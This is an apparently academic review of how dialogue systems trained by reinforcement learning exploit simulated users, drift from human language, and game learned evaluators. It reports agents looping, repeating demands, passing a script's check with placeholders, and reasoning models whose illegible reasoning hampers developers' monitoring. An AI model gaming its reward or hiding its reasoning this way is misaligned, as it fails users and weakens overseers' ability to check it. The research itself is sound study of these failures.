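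Deep Dyna-Q, a method from 2018, trains a dialogue policy with limited use of real users. The policy learns directly from conversations with them, and the same conversations are used to train a "world model", a network that predicts the user's next act and the reward. The policy then gets extra practice by talking to this model. If the world model is inaccurate, the policy learns from behaviour that real users wouldn't show. The successor method, Discriminative Deep Dyna-Q, therefore adds a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real experience from simulated experience. The policy trains on simulated experience only if the discriminator classifies it as realistic.

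Filtering with a discriminator works better against exploitation than against gaps in the simulated user's behaviour. The discriminator could reject a simulated user's reply to a remark that needs no reply, but it could not add a request for another restaurant if the world model never produced one. It also has to learn from the same small number of real conversations as the world model.

Another option is to train the simulated user and the system together, so that both improve. Tseng and colleagues did this, and task completion was slightly higher than when only the system learned. But the simulated user in their test conversations had also been trained with a reward for success, so part of the gain may have come from a user that made the task easier. Shi and colleagues warn that two agents trained together may jointly exploit the task and that their training can be unstable.

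### Language models as simulated users

A developer can now create a simulated user by telling a language model to play one. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes training environments with many kinds of simulated user, from cooperative customers to vague or emotional ones. These users understand almost any sentence and can discuss almost any subject, so they have few of the limitations of a bigram model, but they tend to be too easy to deal with.

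Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated customers with real people on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest ones.

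The simulated customers were more polite and more forthcoming than real people. When OpenAI's GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its turns were polite and only 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's turns. Simulators tended to give all their details at once, like the simulated callers of 2005, who would answer four questions in one go, whereas people often left the agent to ask. When Zhou and colleagues prompted a simulator to behave more like the people in their study, some features improved, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

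Simulated users can make an agent look worse than it is, as well as better. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play both the agent and the customer in the shop tasks. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, and had people play the customer. On tasks that had always failed with the simulated customer, the agent succeeded 31% of the time with Americans. On tasks that had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39% of the time with them.

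Part of the first difference comes from how they chose the tasks. An agent that fails a task five times out of five may just have been unlucky, and would probably do better if it tried again with the simulator. Luck explains the second difference less easily. The average over all the shop tasks was about 68%, so a second attempt with the simulator should have raised the 60% slightly. Still, three tasks per level is a small sample. The choice of language model also mattered, since the same agent succeeded 67% of the time with one simulated customer and 76% with another across all 115 shop tasks.

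The simulator's predictions were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. The agent succeeded 39% of the time with the first group and 51% with the second. A policy trained on such a simulator would have little exposure to the users it already serves worst.

### Do policies trained on language models transfer?

These two studies tested agents that had not trained with the simulators, so they measured how realistic the simulators were, not whether a policy would exploit them. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which presents a method for generating practice tasks, provides evidence on exploitation. In its experiment, two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model trained with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user. The simulated user's temperature was 0.1 for one copy, which made the user's wording predictable, and 1.0 for the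 other.

The agent trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards and learned faster. When GPT-4.1 played the user instead, that agent's score on shop tasks rose until about step 600 or 700 of training and then fell sharply. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, its score stayed high throughout. The agent trained with the more varied user earned lower rewards in training but maintained its performance with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the other agent.

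The agent learned to deal with users like GPT-4.1, then got worse with them as it adapted further to its training partner. Lack of coverage alone would not explain this fall, since an agent that had never encountered such users should have done poorly with them from the start or stopped improving. *LOGIGEN* suggests that the agent may have found phrasings that drew extra hints from the simulator. The scores alone can't confirm this, because an agent could also lose the ability to handle other users' phrasing without learning to exploit the simulator.

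Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether training with simulated users helps real people. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small, 3-billion-parameter assistant. One copy practised with a language model instructed to play a user. This is the usual method, also used by CollabLLM, a 2025 project on training assistants to collaborate over several turns. Another copy practised with the same language model after it had been trained on what people wrote in real conversations with chatbots. Everything else was the same, including the language models that judged the conversations and supplied the reward.

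The table gives the judges' scores out of 100, and how often people preferred each trained assistant to the original.

| Assistant | Score with role-playing user | Score with human-trained user | People's preference over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with human-trained user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

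The two trained assistants looked equally good when Suh and colleagues tested them with the role-playing user, but their scores differed by almost 10 points with the other simulator. In the trial with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing user did no better than the original, although it had gained 20 points in training. It had also gained 12 points in the cross-model test, so even that test was too favourable to it. The people worked only on writing tasks, so their preferences are not exactly comparable with the scores.

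Lack of coverage is the more likely explanation here. In conversations with the human-trained user, the gap between a role-play-trained assistant and the human-trained one widened as the conversation went on and the user's follow-up messages became harder to handle. With a role-playing user, whose follow-ups were orderly and cooperative, the gap stayed about the same. People often described the role-play-trained assistant's writing as stiff and full of bullet points, and one found it "generic and repetitive", but these faults are much milder than confirming a destination to a silent caller.

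Suh and colleagues found no significant improvement in the assistants when they replaced the role-playing user with newer and larger models. A larger model did help when they first trained it on human messages. *MIMESIS* (2026) also replaced its training user, GPT-5.5, with a much smaller model trained to simulate users. The resulting agents scored higher on average with each of the nine simulated users in its tests, and their mean score rose from 26.1 to 29.5. Since all nine were programs, this test could miss a flaw they share.

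Training simulators on human messages does not fully solve the problem either. On τ-bench, Zhou and colleagues found that four models specialised in imitating people resembled real customers less than most general-purpose models did, which they attributed to the specialised models' difficulty in following complicated instructions. A simulated customer has to stick to a given order number and list of conditions, while a simulated user who wants help with a blog post can say almost anything. The simulator that works best for one kind of conversation may therefore be unsuitable for another.

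Some developers now train the user simulators themselves by reinforcement learning. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) compares rewarding a simulator for saying something similar to what the real user said next with rewarding it for passing as that user. The first reward made the content more accurate but did not necessarily make the messages harder to tell from a person's. The paper concludes that the second works better.

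A user simulator rewarded for sounding natural can also exploit the discriminator that judges it. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), the discriminator was given all of the simulated user's messages but none of the assistant's replies. The simulator learned to satisfy the discriminator, but its conversations became less natural and easier to identify as simulated. The paper suggests combining several discriminators that are given different parts of the conversation, so that a simulator would have to satisfy all of them at once.

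## Agents trained against each other: drift away from human language

A rule-based simulated user keeps the meanings of its words fixed. When both sides of a conversation are networks that learn from the same reward, they can change what words mean, drop grammar they don't need, and end up with a code that works only between them, which is called language drift. Researchers measured it between 2017 and 2020 in games of bargaining, translation and picture guessing. It has become a concern again because some recent models write reasoning that people struggle to read.

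### Why a task reward leaves the wording free

Suppose two agents divide some hats and balls, and each earns points only for what it receives. If both start using "hat" for balls and "ball" for hats, every negotiation still ends in the same deal, so the reward doesn't change. With ten words and ten meanings, there are 10! (about 3.6 million) ways to pair them. English is one of these pairings, and two agents that share any other can earn just as much.

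Agents usually start with English, because they learn from human dialogue before reinforcement learning begins. But if a garbled message happens to precede a good deal, policy gradient makes the agent more likely to send it again, and a partner that is also learning gets better at interpreting it. The reward does not favour returning to English, and it may even favour moving away from it, since a word like "the" tells the partner little and the agent could use the space to repeat a word that matters.

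### The bargaining agents and their frozen partner

Lewis and colleagues encountered this drift in 2017 with agents that bargained over books, hats and balls. A network first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. Two copies then bargained with each other, and one of them learned from the points it earned. Both got nothing if they recorded different deals at the end, so each had to understand the other's messages, but the messages didn't have to make sense to people.

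Lewis and colleagues froze the second copy because they had found that the agents diverged from human language when both were learning. A frozen partner keeps using "hat" as people do, so an agent that swaps its words will get the wrong objects. They also made one update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates, which kept the agent's language closer to what people had written.

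Freezing the partner does not by itself prevent drift, because a network responds even to a badly formed message, and that response may be a concession. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018), He, Chen and colleagues trained agents against a frozen partner without any updates on human dialogue. The agents haggled over second-hand goods, generating their messages word by word. Depending on the reward, an agent's three most common sentences made up 82% to 100% of its messages.

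The table gives the results of Lewis and colleagues, with the agent's average points first and its opponent's second. "Planning" means the agent wrote ten candidate messages at each turn, simulated five continuations of each, and sent the message that led to the most points on average.

| Agent | Against the training partner | Deals reached | Against people | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
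| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning and planning | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The agent trained by reinforcement learning easily beat its partner but lost to people. With people, it scored slightly less than the agent that only imitated them (4.3 points against 4.7). It earned slightly more when it reached a deal (6.4 against 6.2), so its lower overall score came from negotiations that people abandoned.

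Language drift probably explains little of this. Lewis and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as a network gets worse at predicting human text. A perplexity of 5 means the network is as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. Reinforcement learning raised perplexity only from 5.47 to 5.86, and all the agents could hold a conversation with people. People walked away when the agents kept repeating their demands, a tactic that exploited the frozen partner much as some booking policies had exploited their simulated users.

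News reports in 2017 claimed that Facebook, where most of the researchers worked, had shut down two chatbots that had invented their own language. But the researchers' paper gives the divergence from human language as the reason for freezing one of the agents, an ordinary change to a training setup. The researchers wanted agents that could bargain with people, so a private code was useless to them. They continued the experiments with the frozen partner and published their code and data.

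### Drift in grammar, meaning and use

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, studied drift in a guessing game. A speaker network described one of two cartoon scenes, and a listener network had to pick out the right one, which random guessing would do half the time. The two networks learned together, and afterwards people took the listener's place.

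| Speaker | Success with its own listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only, no English to start with | 98% | 50% |
| Trained on human captions, no task reward | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then task reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then task reward with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Task reward only chooses among generated captions | 83% | 86% |

The speaker that never learned English did best with its own listener, but people could get no information from its messages. A 2017 study by Kottur and colleagues had already found, according to Lazaridou and colleagues, that agents' invented codes do not build up meanings from parts as human languages do. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, cite 2017 work by Das and colleagues on dialogues about images to support the point that a model can earn a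 high reward without producing human language.

The third row is better evidence of the effect of reinforcement learning, because that speaker started with good English. The task reward raised its success with its own listener by 5 points but lowered its success with people by 16. Testing an agent with a different partner therefore reveals drift, just as it reveals when a policy exploits its simulator.

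Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift. One is structural drift, a loss of grammar. The speaker in the third row described one scene as "it is camping camping" and kept repeating "camping". A separate language model can detect this because it gives such sentences a very low probability.

Semantic drift is a change in what words refer to. One speaker used "tree" to mean the ground in a sentence that was still grammatical, so a language model alone would be less likely to detect the change. Detecting it requires comparing the sentence with the scene or with captions people wrote for the scene.

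**Pragmatic drift** is harder to detect because the sentence can be fluent and true. To isolate it, Lazaridou and colleagues restricted the speaker to captions that people had written for the correct scene. In one round it chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, so a person could only guess. The listener network still picked correctly because training had given the sentence an extra meaning for the two agents. When only the speaker's choice of caption was learned from the reward, people picked the correct scene 92% of the time and the listener network 88%. When both agents could also change how they processed images, people were correct 88% of the time and the network 96%.

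Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a translation game with two networks. One translated French captions into English, and the other translated that English into German. The reward depended only on the probability the second network assigned to the correct German, so the English was free to change. Each caption also had a human English translation, so the researchers could measure drift in every message by comparing it with that translation.

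Both networks had learned to translate before the game began, and both kept learning during it. The second network's German improved from 16.3 to 24.5 on BLEU, which scores overlap with human text, while the first network's English fell from 27.2 to 12.4. For a picture of an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the first network wrote "a old teaching black watching on the" and then "table" six times. The second network still correctly produced the German for an older man. In one run, "punk" came to mean "child". It appeared in 15 of the 35 messages where the human translation had "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words.

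The drift affected grammar most. The drifted English contained 38% of the nouns in the human translations, nearly as many as in a version trained to stay fluent, but far fewer of the small grammatical words. This fits the idea that the agents kept what the partner needed. Training also gave the network no incentive to end its messages, so Lee and colleagues had to cap their length.

### Letting the reward choose what to say but not how to say it

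Older task-oriented systems could not drift out of English, because their policies only picked dialogue acts. A system by He and colleagues restored this protection for open-ended haggling. Simple rules turned each message into a rough dialogue act, such as proposing a price of $150. A network chose the next act, and the program then retrieved a suitable sentence from human negotiations and filled in the price. Reinforcement learning changed only the choice of act.

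"Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues" tested three rewards: the agent's own profit, the fairness of the deal and the length of the conversation. People then haggled with each agent over goods from real advertisements and rated how reasonable its behaviour was for a human, from 1 to 5.

| Reward | Agent that chooses words | Agent that chooses acts |
|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 3.0 | 3.3 |
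| Own profit | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Fairness | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Length | 1.9 | 3.0 |

Real people scored 4.3. Reinforcement learning lowered the word-choosing agents' scores by more than a point each and the act-choosing agents' scores by at most half a point. Some of the act-choosing agents' advantage comes from their design, since they reuse human sentences and their grammar is therefore unlikely to deteriorate.

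An agent that chooses dialogue acts can still learn a bad strategy. When rewarded for profit, one such agent refused to lower its demands and reached a deal with people only 22% of the time. He et al. attribute this to the frozen partner it trained against, which often gave in after a few turns of insistence. An agent that chose its acts by imitation and set its prices with a split-the-difference rule reached a deal 75% of the time and got a rating of 3.6.

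The reward for length is a real example of training a system to keep talking. As a buyer, the act-choosing agent learned to delay making an offer and to ask more questions, which made up 42% of its messages, compared with 30% for the other models. But its conversations with people averaged 11.8 turns, fewer than the 14.0 for the same design before reinforcement learning, so the tactics that kept a simulated seller talking evidently did not work on people.

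Zhao and colleagues had a network learn its own set of acts, so they did not have to write a list by hand as He and colleagues did. For each turn, one part of the network picks a code made of ten symbols, each with 20 possible values, and a second part turns the code into a sentence. There are $20^{10}$ codes, about ten trillion, so they can represent far more than a hand-written list. Both parts first learn from human dialogue, and reinforcement learning then changes only the part that picks the code. Choosing codes also makes learning easier, because the agent makes one decision per turn instead of one per word, and a conversation may contain hundreds of words.

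They compared the two designs on the bargaining game of Lewis and colleagues. The word-choosing agent had both of the original precautions, a frozen partner and one update on human dialogue for every four on reward. The code-choosing agent had no updates on human dialogue during reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Points | Perplexity | Different messages used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, before reinforcement learning | 3.75 | 5.23 | 109 |
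| Words, after | 7.61 | 8.23 | 5 |
| Codes, before | 2.65 | 5.35 | 58 |
| Codes, after | 7.27 | 6.14 | 202 |

The word-choosing agent won slightly more points while using only five different messages in all the test negotiations. It had learned that the partner would eventually give in to repeated requests for the hat and ball. Its messages were often good English, such as "I need the hat and ball". The original precautions did not prevent degenerate behaviour in this case, even where they preserved the grammar.

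A table of final scores hides how much language an agent gave up on the way to them. Zhao and colleagues therefore plotted reward against perplexity. If version $i$ of an agent, saved during training, has reward $R_i$ and perplexity $p_i$, the height of the curve at $x$ is

$$y(x) = \max_i \{R_i : p_i < x\}$$

This is the highest reward available at a perplexity below $x$. With a limit of 7, the code-choosing agent earns at least 7.27 points, while the final version of the word-choosing agent is excluded because its perplexity is too high. The measure is useful, but perplexity depends on how well an agent predicts human messages, not on whether people can read the agent's own messages. An agent that says only five sentences, all fluent, has a high perplexity because it now assigns low probability to the thousands of other things people say.

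Zhao and colleagues also trained both designs on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about travel and tourism. Here the system had no partner responding to it. It wrote replies to the turns of a recorded conversation, and a script checked whether they contained the information the user had asked for. The word-choosing agent's success rose from 61% to 79%, close to the human 82%, but its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human replies, fell from 18.9 to 1.4. It had learned to pass the script's check by listing placeholders for train numbers and times with hardly any sentence around them. The code-choosing agent also reached 79%, and its BLEU score fell less, from 19.1 to 12.8. Zhao and colleagues did not test the agents with people, so we don't know how many users either one would have satisfied.

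The most successful speaker in the guessing game relied on the same separation. A frozen network generated 20 captions for the scene, and the reward trained only the choice among them. People understood this speaker 86% of the time, compared with 78% for the one trained on captions alone. As Lazaridou and colleagues point out, the method depends on the frozen network producing a suitable sentence. That is easy when captioning a given picture but much harder in open conversation.

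### Keeping the words themselves close to English

Other researchers let the reward change the wording but tried to limit how far it drifted. Lee and colleagues added a language model's score to the French-to-English translator's reward to encourage probable English. In another version, they also added a score from a network that measured how well the message matched the picture.

| Training | English (BLEU) | German (BLEU) |
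|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second translator learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, task reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| With the language model score | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| With the language model and picture scores | 24.8 | 28.1 |

The language model score fixed most of the grammar, but some messages now ended in stray quotation marks, which are common in the text that language models learn from and rare in captions. A message could also score well as probable English and still have the wrong meaning. The picture score addressed this problem, and Lee and colleagues found no words with swapped meanings, such as "punk" for "child", in the version that used both scores.

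Both scores also improved the German, even though they restricted the code the agents could use. Lee and colleagues suggest that these constraints narrowed the search to a more stable language. A private code might have worked as well as English in principle, but the agents had to find and learn it while it kept changing.

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, trained a translator in rounds, without picture or language model scores. Each round starts by copying the current translator, called the student, to make a teacher. The teacher trains on the task for a limited number of steps, during which it may begin to drift. It then translates a set of sentences, and the student learns to imitate those translations. The next teacher is a copy of the improved student.

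The idea comes from research on how human languages evolve. A learner with few examples picks up regular patterns more easily than odd exceptions, so passing a language from teacher to student should filter out some of the oddities. In most rounds, a language model did assign a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

In the same translation game, ordinary training on the task raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at about its original level. When Lu and colleagues stopped the rounds partway and continued with ordinary training, the English soon deteriorated while the German kept improving.

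In this experiment, Lu and colleagues trained the first translator by passing the error in the German back through the English message instead of using policy gradient. The goal was the same, and the English still drifted. The drift therefore comes from training on a goal that leaves out the wording, whether or not the training method is reinforcement learning.

They also tested a method close to that of the bargaining agents, adding ordinary training on human translations to training on the task. A heavy weight on the human text preserved the English but lowered the German score by up to 3.6 points, while a light weight let the English drift. In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), Lu, Singhal and colleagues trained for longer, and the English suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps. A heavier weight on the human text only delayed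 the collapse. At about the same point, the changes that would improve performance on the task began to conflict with those that would improve the fit to the human text. The bargaining agents trained on only 4,086 simulated conversations, perhaps too few for such a collapse to appear.

Seeded iterated learning also had a problem, which was that its translators became worse at predicting what people write. The follow-up combined the two methods by training the teacher on both the task and human text, while the student only imitated the teacher. This avoided the collapse and produced the best English of the methods compared by the end of training.

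### Reasoning text that the reward ignores

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR), in which a program checks only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. The model writes this reasoning and then uses it to produce the answer, so it is both speaker and listener, and both are learning. Lewis and colleagues froze one of their two agents, but this has no simple equivalent when speaker and listener are the same network.

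*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) collects several reports of strange reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, switched between English and Chinese in its reasoning. Penalising this made the text easier to read but worsened the model's performance. A passage of reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5 contains fragments such as "Ear illusions". Jose (2025) found that removing the illegible parts of models' reasoning considerably reduced their performance, so the models were apparently using those parts. Such text matters because developers read a model's reasoning to check what it intends to do.

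Mixing two languages may not be drift at all, since Sullivan and Koller note that bilingual people do it too. To say exactly what they mean by drift, they compare the model with an ideal distribution $P$ of what people would write. Let $x$ be the prompt, $z$ the reasoning and $y$ the answer. The language drift of a model $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{z,y} P(z,y \mid x)\,\log\frac{P(z,y \mid x)}{\pi(z,y \mid x)}\right]$$

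This measure of drift is a KL divergence averaged over what people would write, whereas the KL penalty averages over what the model writes. The drift therefore becomes large when a model stops giving much probability to things people would write, even if everything it does write is plain English. For example, a model that always gave the same clear explanation would have infinite drift.

Their first theorem states that RLVR permits unlimited drift. The proof uses a model that responds to each prompt with the reasoning people are least likely to write, followed by the answer most likely to be correct. This model is mixed with the original model, and its share is increased. The reward never falls, because only the answer counts, while the drift grows without limit. This proves that the reward does not prevent drift, but not that training will produce it.

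The second theorem concerns supervised fine-tuning, which is likelihood training on example answers that include the reasoning. If a model never fits the examples worse than it did at the start, its drift stays below some finite limit, because making their reasoning extremely improbable would worsen the fit. The limit may be high, and Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular fine-tuned model could drift more than one trained by RLVR.

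According to the third theorem, any limit on drift also limits the reward. For every limit $\epsilon$, there is a looser limit $\delta$ under which the best possible reward is strictly higher. This is because the policy with the highest possible reward always gives the answer most likely to be correct. Its drift is infinite because it assigns zero probability to other answers that people would sometimes give.

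Sullivan and Koller conclude that it may be impossible to make reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance. The theorem does not establish this because, as they note, the drift may lie entirely in the answer. Suppose a model reasons exactly as people do, and that after any piece of reasoning people give the right answer 90% of the time. If the model is also right 90% of the time, its drift is zero. With the same reasoning, the drift is 0.14 if the model is right 99% of the time, about 1.06 at 99.9999%, and infinite at 100%.

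They reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that reasons like a person and then gives the right answer must mean something different by the same words. That is a fair point about such problems, but a model could also write new, correct reasoning in clear English, and their definition would count that as drift too. The theorem also doesn't quantify how much reward is lost under a given limit, and they have not yet tested it experimentally. In the translation game, keeping the messages close to English improved the result.

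Sullivan and Koller expect drift mainly when a model has to learn something new, rather than bring out an ability it already has. They trained three small models on school mathematics problems, five times by RLVR and five times by supervised fine-tuning. To measure legibility, they cut each piece of reasoning short at ten different points and had three other models guess where it was leading without seeing the question. A negative number in the last column means the reasoning from RLVR was harder to follow than the reasoning from fine-tuning.

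| Model | Correct before training | Correct after RLVR | Correct after fine-tuning | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The first column adds correct first and last answers, because the untrained models often answered a question and then invented more questions. Qwen could already solve most of the problems it solved later, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Its reasoning was equally legible after RLVR and fine-tuning. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, and their reasoning was less legible after RLVR than after fine-tuning. Copies of these two models trained separately by RLVR were also worse at following each other's reasoning than fine-tuned copies were, which suggests that each copy had drifted in its own direction.

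With only three models, novelty is hard to separate from other differences. The comparison is also between two kinds of training, not between the same model before and after RLVR. Fine-tuning taught the models to copy clear worked solutions, so part of the gap could come from fine-tuning making reasoning clearer. The drift was also mild. In one careless but readable example, Llama was asked about a $100 dog grooming session and wrote that the total cost of the dog was $100.

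### Human feedback and wording

These results are not evidence that RLHF causes language drift. Sullivan and Koller's experiments used no human judgements and no reward model, and their first theorem assumes a reward that ignores the reasoning. In RLHF, a reward model normally scores the words the user will read, so the reward depends on the wording. An assistant that answered in a private code would lose reward if the reward model recognised the code as unintelligible.

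The same cause could recur in any text that the reward model does not score. If developers use that model to score only the final reply, the reasoning before it is as unconstrained as it is under RLVR. Many assistants are trained with both a reward model and RLVR, so we cannot tell from an assistant's strange reasoning which one produced it.

The third theorem's argument applies to RLHF without a KL penalty, but there it predicts that the policy will keep giving the same output, such as only the top-scoring joke. That policy's drift is infinite by Sullivan and Koller's definition, although the joke may be in perfect English.

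Users also complain about odd wording in the replies themselves. Sullivan and Koller give an example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge. They don't trace this style to a particular kind of training. Raters could mark down such wording in replies, but not in reasoning they never see.

Sullivan and Koller deliberately exclude another kind of failure, in which a model learns to repeat a single token because a trained sentiment classifier gives it a high score. In that case, the wording determines the reward, and the classifier's score is badly wrong.

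## Trained evaluators as the reward: fixed, copied and template replies

The 2016 formula for good conversation missed any loop of more than two lines, and a success bonus works only if someone knows what the user wanted. Researchers therefore began to train networks to judge conversations and used their scores as the reward. Li, Monroe and colleagues, several of whom had written the 2016 formula, replaced it in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017) because, as they had already conceded, no such formula could cover everything. Su, Gašić and colleagues used a trained evaluator in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) because, outside an experiment, nobody tells a booking system what the caller wants, so the program can't check whether it succeeded.

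A learned evaluator also makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning makes the replies it scores highly more likely, even when the score is wrong. If the evaluator stays fixed, the policy can settle on these wrongly scored replies. Continuing to train the evaluator alongside the policy can correct some of its mistakes, but may make training unstable.

### A discriminator that separates people from machines

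Li and colleagues trained a discriminator to estimate the probability that a person wrote a given reply to a message, and used that probability as the chatbot's reward. They updated the discriminator five times for every update of the chatbot, with human replies as positive examples and the chatbot's own as negative ones. A chatbot that starts answering everything with "I don't know" should therefore soon lose its reward for that reply.

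When Li and colleagues trained the chatbot on this reward alone, its perplexity rose sharply after a few hours. Their explanation is that the chatbot sometimes gets worse by accident, and the discriminator then classifies all its replies as machine-generated. Every reply earns a low reward, so the chatbot can't learn from the reward which replies would be better. This is a failure of optimisation, much like that of the cinema system that never made a booking. They fixed it by adding ordinary likelihood training on human replies, as Lewis and colleagues did with their bargaining agents in the same year.

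With that addition, judges preferred the chatbot's single replies to those of a mutual information model 62% of the time, and preferred the mutual information model's replies 18% of the time. The chatbot trained with the 2016 reward had barely won the same kind of comparison. In three-turn conversations, the new chatbot won 72% of comparisons and lost 10%. The 2016 and 2017 results are only loosely comparable, because the 2017 systems also used hand-written rules against very short replies and repeated words.

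Li and colleagues also trained a separate evaluator to test finished chatbots. Replies indistinguishable from human ones would fool it half the time. Their best chatbot fooled it 10% of the time, but an ordinary chatbot that drew its words at random fooled it 37% of the time, even though some of its replies were nonsense, such as "objects pick objects up objects objects objects objects". They caught the problem with a second test, in which a better chatbot's replies should be easier for a classifier to tell from random human sentences. The classifier was right 95% of the time for their best chatbot and 68% for the one that drew its words at random. A policy trained to fool the first evaluator, with that evaluator kept fixed, might well have learned to talk nonsense.

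### Success estimated from callers' ratings

Su and colleagues trained a telephone system that recommended restaurants in Cambridge. A successful call earned 20 points, minus 1 for each turn, and the caller's answer to a question at the end determined whether the call had succeeded. Paid callers often answered carelessly, and ordinary users may not want to answer at all. The researchers therefore trained a reward model to predict the answer. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and allowed for some wrong ratings.

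After an initial period, the system asked for a rating only when the predicted chance of success was between 15% and 85%. It needed about 150 ratings over 850 calls. In the last 350 of those calls, callers reported success 90.9% of the time, compared with 87.1% for a system that used every caller's rating directly as its reward.

The policies did not collapse, although the reward model was poor at recognising failure. Of the calls for which it had not requested a rating, callers considered 204 failures, and the model counted about half of these as successes. The policy chose among only 20 kinds of act and trained on hundreds of calls instead of many thousands, which probably limited the damage. It probably also helped that the reward model kept learning from the policy's calls and requested a human rating when it was uncertain, which made strange new behaviour more likely to be checked.

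### Rewards inferred from human conversations

Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019), in *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, needed no ratings. They assumed that people in recorded conversations mostly behave sensibly and looked for a reward that would explain their behaviour. Their evaluator gives a value $f(s,a)$ to each act $a$ in each state $s$, and it learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[f(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[f(s,a)]$$

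The value therefore rises for acts that people use and falls for acts that the policy uses. At every turn the policy receives $f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$, whose second term rewards variety.

This policy succeeded in 86.5% of conversations about travel and tourism with an agenda-based simulated user. The same learner with a hand-written reward succeeded in 59.1%, and the people in the recordings in 75.0%, partly because some forgot to ask for everything they were supposed to. With a neural simulated user, which often responded unreasonably, the learned reward hardly helped: the policy succeeded 19.7% of the time, compared with 18.3% for the hand-written reward. A policy trained with another learned reward, given only at the end of each conversation, succeeded 61.2% of the time with the agenda-based user. Takanobu and colleagues think it got stuck in a local optimum because it had mainly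 learned taxi bookings, which involve the fewest slots.

Shimoyama, Morimura and colleagues (2023), in *Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs well?*, tested the effect of the formula's second term by removing it. Without that term, the evaluator gives a high value to anything people did, so the policy gains by making the conversation longer. If every turn is worth 1 point and the discount factor is 0.99, an ordinary 8-turn conversation earns 7.7 points and a loop that runs to the 40-turn limit earns 33. The policy did learn to loop. In one example, the user keeps asking for details of a restaurant and the system keeps replying, "Would you like to try abc restaurant?"

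With the second term restored, an act lost value when the policy used it more than people did, and loops became rarer during training. But the success rate began to fall after the tenth of 50 rounds. The policy increasingly told the simulated user that nothing matched its request, and the simulated user then ended the conversation. Shimoyama and colleagues attribute this to mode collapse, a common problem in training against a discriminator, in which a model reproduces only a few of the behaviours in its data. The success rate did not decline when they removed conversations containing the "nothing matched" act from the human data.

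Their own method fixed the evaluator before training the policy and deducted 30,000 points whenever the policy repeated an act in the same state. This deduction reintroduced a hand-written rule against repetition into a method designed to avoid hand-written rewards. The new method succeeded more often than the original, but they tested it only with a simulated user.

### What happens when a chatbot trains on a quality metric

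Other researchers trained evaluators to replace human judges in tests of chatbots. ADEM, an early metric of this kind, learned from human ratings, while later ones such as USR did not need them. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) cite a finding that deleting a reply's punctuation raised its ADEM score in 64% of cases. They used the metrics as rewards to find such weaknesses automatically.

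Their policy was BlenderBot, a capable chatbot from Facebook. They trained it by actor-critic, a form of policy gradient in which a second network estimates how much reward to expect. Each run lasted 15 epochs of 500 updates, with one metric as the only reward and nothing to keep the policy close to the original chatbot. They tested six metrics on three collections of conversations, ran each of the 18 combinations ten times, and selected the highest-scoring run for each combination.

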